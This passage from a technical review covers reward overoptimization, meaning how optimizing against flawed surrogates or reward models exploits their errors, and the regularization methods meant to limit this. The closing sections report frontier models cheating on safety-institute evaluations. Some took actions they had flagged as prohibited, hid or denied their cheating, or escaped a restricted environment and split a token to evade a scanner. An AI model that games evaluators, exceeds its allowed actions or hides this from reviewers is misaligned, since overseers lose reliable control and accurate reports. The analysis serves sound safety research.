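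The tasks also differ in how far the true score can drop when a search leaves the data. The true score for Ant comes from a physics simulator, in which a badly proportioned robot can fail completely. For Superconductor, as Kim and colleagues note, it comes from a random forest, a learned model that averages the measured values of similar materials. Its output stays within the range of those values, so even an impossible material gets an ordinary score. TF-Bind-8 has only 65,536 possible sequences, and the data contain half of them, so no search can go far from the data. These limits may explain why plain ascent does well on Superconductor and TF-Bind-8, and they make good results on those tasks weak evidence that a method protects against exploitation.

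### Accuracy along the path of the search

Qian and colleagues also ask what a surrogate must learn from a fixed data set for optimization to succeed. They first collect earlier proofs that high average accuracy isn't enough. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a reasonable number of samples is enough to predict typical values accurately, and an algorithm that can query the function finds the minimum quickly. Yet no algorithm that works only from such samples can guarantee a design whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The functions depend on a hidden division of the variables into groups. The value of almost every design can be predicted from the samples, but the part of the division that determines where the minimum is can't be.

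Their proposed alternative, algorithm-dependent learnability, requires accuracy only at the designs that the search evaluates. Consider choosing ten clinic sites to serve as many people as possible. A greedy search adds whichever site gives the largest increase, and each addition helps less as the areas overlap. If the surrogate is within a fraction β of the truth for every combination that this search evaluates, including those it rejects, their theorem guarantees the following share of the best possible result:

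| Surrogate error β | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 10% | 30% |

For gradient descent on a convex function, the condition concerns slopes instead of values. If the surrogate's gradient is off by at most ζ at each step, the result after T steps exceeds the true minimum by at most

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

where D is the diameter of the search region and G is the steepest true slope. With D = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the second term is 0.1, and taking more steps doesn't reduce it.

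Accuracy along the path alone can't rule out a better design elsewhere. The theorems rule it out by also assuming that the true function has diminishing returns in the first case and is convex in the second. A robot's performance need not have either property. The path also depends on the surrogate, so developers can't check the condition with past data unless the search stays among known designs.

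UGTL applies the idea informally, and Qian and colleagues say that the theorems motivate the method without proving that it works. UGTL links known designs into sequences that lead from poor designs to better ones. Each step goes to a nearby design, preferably in a direction where a group of surrogates predicts improvement, and this preference weakens where the surrogates disagree. A diffusion model trains on the half of the sequences that improve most, then generates continuations toward a target 30% or 50% above the best known score. Finally, UGTL groups the most promising designs into 128 clusters and proposes one from each, so that a single error in the surrogates is less likely to spoil every proposal.

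### When the best designs lie outside the data

*Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) observes that most existing methods discourage high predictions for designs unlike the data. This also discourages real discoveries. On Ant, CMA-ES without this restriction averaged 1.712, far above the best design in the full data set, while UGTL reached 0.958 and COMs 0.916. Its results varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 0.754), and on D'Kitty it did worse than the best known design. Still, the Ant result shows that the cautious methods missed designs that score much better in the simulator.

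How much caution is worthwhile depends on the number of true tests. In the LogP task, plain Bayesian optimization gave the worst results of these methods with one test and the best with 128. If each proposal from a bold search has an independent 5% chance of being excellent, 128 tests have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one excellent design. COMs show the opposite pattern, as their mean rank worsens from 5.5 with one test to 8.5 with 128. Reporting only the best of 128 designs therefore favors bold methods and hides how bad most of their proposals may be.

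The best search strategy can also depend on how much harm a failed test does and whether more tests will follow. Testing a bad molecule in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but in another of Yao and colleagues' tasks, choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a bad proposal could injure a patient. Kim and colleagues explain that a search with more tests to come benefits from trying designs with uncertain scores, because the results improve the surrogate. A search with no further tests usually has to avoid such designs.

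## Language-model experiments and observations of deployed models

A simulator can supply the true score of a robot design, but nothing comparable exists for a language model's answer to an open question. Measuring how quality changes during optimization would take far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

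### A gold reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues treated the output of the 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true score. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, they could follow the true score well past its peak.

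Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between reward models. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-N would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and would lose the whole gain only at a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at d = 0,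 where its slope is infinite.

Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the true score and the error are independent and Gaussian, the expected gain in the true score is a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy score:

Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, however far optimization goes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in true reward mainly to errors on answers unlike the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after extra length stops helping.

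Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

More preference data also helped once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, even large proxies did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The proxies evidently lacked information that more training on the same data could not supply.

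Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods' curves looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

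### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones but the same gold scores. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, which they describe as "akin to early stopping".

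The theory predicts the higher proxy score, since the KL-penalized optimum has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL divergence. In these runs, the extra proxy score was entirely error. Because the penalty resembled early stopping, which regularizes the Landweber iteration, it could protect the model, but only if its strength was right.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to their settings, so it may not apply to other training setups. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some regularization.

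They also used the fitted curve to estimate the value of collecting new labels during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each starts with a reward model trained on fresh labels, the final gain is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

A single round gains b·d at the distance d where its gain peaks. Four rounds covering the same total distance would add b·d·log 4, making the gain about 2.4 times as large. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

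Because the gold model defines the true score, the experiments don't measure mistakes in the human labels or differences between what people choose and what they want.

### How much optimization the preference data support

Wang and colleagues later reported the same rise and fall for methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

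In their model, the true scores of all possible answers are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. For a policy with KL divergence K from the reference policy, the gain in the average true score is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the KL bound from the section on flawed scores, applied to the true score instead of the error. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, since the scores are independent, carry no information about any other answer. At best, a policy can pick the highest of about 2pM Gaussian values, and that maximum grows slowly with M. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

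Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested whether the gold score follows the same shape. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached for N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but barely separate √(log M) from log M, although √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

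The theory suggests loosening the KL penalty as more data arrive. With ten times as many comparisons, the allowed KL divergence can rise by 1.2 if one uses the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable, or by 2.3 if one uses the upper limit on the gain. For best-of-N, this means three to ten times as many samples. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of fixed samples that approximates the KL-penalized optimum, but they trained no policies and used no human labels.

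### Avoiding steep peaks in the score

A limit on the amount of optimization leaves the direction of the search unchanged. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the direction by steering training away from places where the score is steep. If J is the average proxy score as a function of the network's weights, they maximize

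J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ is the penalty strength. They reason that the true score changes gradually between answers with similar meanings, so a sudden jump in the proxy score is probably an error.

This penalty depends on the slope of the score rather than on distance. Suppose the score has a bell-shaped peak with height 1 and width 0.05, and γ is 0.01. At the top, the slope is zero and so is the penalty. One width away, the score is 0.61 but the penalty is 1.47, so the penalized score is −0.86. A gradient search that starts outside the peak would therefore turn back before reaching it. If the peak had a width of 1, the penalty one width away would be only 0.004. Like the smoothing of surrogates in design problems, the method steers the search away from real narrow peaks as much as false ones, and it doesn't prevent the search from climbing a broad false peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge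 that it could even encourage exploitation if the score has a flat but incorrect maximum.

They also prove a link between flat maxima and accurate scores, but the proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a true score with limited slope. Language models choose discrete tokens, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

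The table shows the main results for Qwen 2.5 models. For the instruction-following tasks, the evaluator was a reward model, and the figures are the percentages of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to a reference answer. The other figures are accuracies on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where the evaluator was either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5.

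| Task and evaluator | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
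| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The value of a KL penalty depended on the evaluator. With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the small model's accuracy by 8 points. With the language-model judge, training without the penalty reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with it improved accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add needless brackets and HTML tags, which misled the judge.

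A KL penalty can do more than stop training early. In the instruction-following experiments, Ackermann and colleagues applied early stopping to every method, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty merely stopped training early, but they used different models and a different training algorithm, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Some of the gradient penalty's benefit may come from steadier training instead of better protection against errors. The penalty added 3 to 4 points even with the fixed rule, which is hard to exploit when the answer is a number. With the judge, it added 20 points for the 0.5B model, so most of that improvement probably came from avoiding the judge's errors. As in several earlier comparisons, these results are for the best strength of each penalty.

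They also tested reference resets, the periodic updates of the reference policy that GARDO used for image generators. According to the posterior formula, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Each stage multiplies an output's probability by exp(r̂/β), apart from normalization, so k stages at strength β give the same policy as one stage at strength β/k. But resets did better on a summarization task with a gold reward model. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without them, and no fixed β did as well as resets.

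The difference must come from the training path, which the formula for the exact optimum does not include. Within each stage, the gradient first rose and then shrank after the score leveled off, and the reward model's error on the current outputs shrank with it. Ackermann and colleagues therefore interpret resets as an indirect gradient penalty. However, resets made almost no difference for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same task, and on the instruction-following tasks they did about as well as a fixed reference or slightly worse.

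### Measuring distance inside the reward model

The small regression example showed that a penalty works better when it charges more for moves in directions where the training data vary little. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this idea to the features that a reward model computes from an answer. They first train the reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, s, that retains what predicts people's choices and discards as much else as possible. If answers from the reference policy have mean μ and covariance Σ in this latent space, the penalty on a new answer is a multiple of its Mahalanobis distance, which weights each direction as in the regression example:

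√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

A KL penalty discourages changes in word probabilities, whereas this one allows a complete rewording if the features stay within their usual range.

Because the penalty uses the distance rather than its square, it can in principle offset exploitation completely. Suppose the evaluator's error grows by at most h per unit of this distance, and the penalty increases by γ per unit. If an answer at distance d has a higher penalized score than an answer at the mean, its true score is higher by at least (γ − h)d. So when γ is greater than h, that answer can't be worse than the one at the mean. As with the squared penalty, the bound h must hold for every answer the search can reach.

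Miao and colleagues compared the penalties on four language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B, all obtained with their compressed reward model. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the latent-space penalty won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Prompts | Against no penalty | Against a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 13.0 |
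| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 18.6 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 27.3 |

On the first two prompt sets, which ask for help with ordinary tasks, training against the compressed reward model needed little regularization, and the KL penalty mainly limited improvement. On the last two, which contain harmful requests, training without a penalty did worse, and the KL penalty did nearly as well as the new latent-space penalty, whose advantage was that it did not require a different choice for each kind of prompt.

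It also provides a warning that doesn't require true scores. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. With 100 features, for example, it averages 100 and exceeds 136 only 1% of the time. A developer can track the share of answers above this threshold and stop training when it rises sharply. In the experiments, the share rose sharply when GPT-4 also began to label more answers as exploitative, based on signs such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevance.

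The alarm detects unusual answers, so an unusually good one could also set it off. The pattern appeared in the compressed latent space, but Miao and colleagues did not find it reliably in an ordinary reward model's features. GPT-4 both judged the answers and identified the exploitative ones, so any error in its preferences could affect both results. The penalty is weakest for features that already vary widely among normal answers. If length is such a feature, a policy can exploit a preference for longer answers with little penalty.

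### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often deal with a known bias directly, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can redirect optimization toward another bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a larger reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs for each value of λ. The table shows the results with no length penalty and with the strongest one, λ = 8.

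| Measure | No length penalty | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that and the average length would have considered the correction a success. A KL penalty in all the runs did not prevent the problem. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident. The loss of accuracy might also come partly from leaving out useful reasoning, and the experiment doesn't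 separate this effect from overconfidence.

A Gaussian example shows how the redirection can happen. Suppose the proxy score gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence. Both features have variance 1 under the reference policy, with a covariance of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The KL-penalized optimum moves the average features by the covariance matrix times the score's weights, divided by β. With β = 1:

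| Score rewards | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the increase in confidence, although the score's weight on confidence hasn't changed. If the covariance were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the increase in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. With no covariance and a fixed β, the increase would stay at 1.0. But if the developer then lowered β to restore the original KL divergence, confidence would increase by 1.4.

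Penalties that cover only part of the unknown have a similar effect in reconstruction. In the two-pixel example, a small squared penalty on both pixels gives (5, 5), but a penalty on the first pixel alone gives (0, 10). The brightness moves to the unpenalized pixel, and the fit to the data stays perfect. The parallel is partial because the reading fixes the sum of the pixels, but nothing fixes the total bias in a policy. In a policy, the redirection depends on how the features vary together and how the developer sets β.

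The example also shows why testing the corrected evaluator on a fixed set of answers isn't enough. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results whether the correction works, strengthens another bias, or overcorrects and lowers the true score. This holds for any statistic computed on the set, even if every answer's true score is known. The proof keeps the test answers and the evaluator the same and changes only the reference policy, which is similar to changing the covariance above. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to optimize against the evaluator before and after the correction, then compare the true score and the other suspected biases in the resulting answers.

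A published correction for length illustrates the danger. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and found that, with all prompts pooled, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected models favored shorter answers, and three of these correlations were stronger than the original ones. On GSM8K, one model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

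Their survey of 30 published works found none that reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without strengthening another. Twelve found that the optimized policy had improved but didn't measure the other relevant biases. Even a test of every suspected bias wouldn't show whether a correction had strengthened one that nobody thought to measure.

### What current training methods do with the KL penalty

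Developers of reasoning models often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer, and published methods differ in whether they then keep a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it to let their models move further from the starting point, while those of Kimi kept it for stability. These examples date from 2025, and newer models may be trained differently.

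The case for dropping the penalty is strong if the checker is reliable. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the reference policy is right with probability q. The posterior formula then gives the optimized policy a success rate of

q·exp(1/β) / (q·exp(1/β) + 1 − q)

For a hard problem with q = 0.001 and β = 0.2, the optimal policy's success rate is only 13%. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an ordinary KL penalty always keeps this rate below 100% if the reference policy is imperfect. It proposes penalizing only changes in the relative frequencies of the correct answers. The optimal policy then solves the problem every time while preserving the variety of its solutions.

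This remedy relies on a sound checker. Suppose a problem is impossible, and the checker accepts only answers that tamper with the test, which the reference policy produces once in a million attempts. With an ordinary KL penalty and β = 0.1, the optimal policy tampers about 2% of the time. If the penalty applies only among accepted answers, the optimal policy always tampers, because every accepted answer does. The ordinary penalty may therefore be the main protection when the checker is unsound, even if it seems needlessly restrictive when the checker is sound.

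A KL penalty can also use a different reference. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) penalize divergence from the recent version of the model that generated the training data, and they update this reference during training. The method is meant to keep training stable when the data are slightly out of date, and it improved results on tasks such as tool use and games. Like reference resets, it sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move in total. One therefore can't tell much about how well a developer's KL penalty protects against exploitation without knowing its reference and strength.

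### Cheating by deployed models

Tests show that exploitation occurs in released models as well as in small experiments. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI looked for models that completed a task by exploiting the task or its environment instead of using the ability being tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises and then carried out those actions.

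The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models asked about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, and that they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks the differences come from how developers train and align each model. The Next Web also describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its restricted environment during internal use and split up an authentication token to get it past a scanner.

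These observations can't show how much a KL penalty helps. Two companies' models differ in their training data, tasks, evaluators, monitoring and instructions as well as in any penalty. A company may also add a penalty because its earlier models cheated, which would make penalties look harmful in a simple comparison. The tests also measure something slightly different from exploitation during training. A model that tampers with AISI's test is exploiting the test's scoring, and it may have learned to do so from errors in a training evaluator, from examples in its data or from a general habit of finishing tasks by any means.

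To isolate the penalty's effect, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same evaluator, change only the penalty, and measure each copy's true score. Gao et al. and Ackermann et al. did this for small models. Comparisons between released products can't replace such an experiment, however many runs they include.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be an improvement for users if it reflects how the models behave in practice, but it wouldn't show that the evaluators used in training are sound.

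How much cheating reviewers see depends on how often they catch it as well as how often the model cheats. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and reviewers catch 80% of the cases, they see cheating in 8% of runs. If a later model cheats just as often but they catch only 20% of the cases, they see it in 2%. The Decoder reports that AISI warned more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. Developers may also have trained away the kinds of cheating that reviewers recognize, which could strengthen other faults, as with the length penalty. A model can also exploit an evaluator's errors through overconfidence or flattery without breaking any rule, so a test for cheating wouldn't count these faults.

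Even perfect detection would cover only the outputs that the current policy produces, and a limited sample of those can miss rare failures. The evaluator may also have serious errors that a penalty or a short training run has kept the policy from reaching. A developer can look for these errors by optimizing a test copy of the policy further, with a weaker penalty and in a secure environment, and collecting trusted labels for its outputs. If the true score soon starts to fall, the deployed model's good behavior depends on limited optimization, and the evaluator may not be safe to use for a longer training run.
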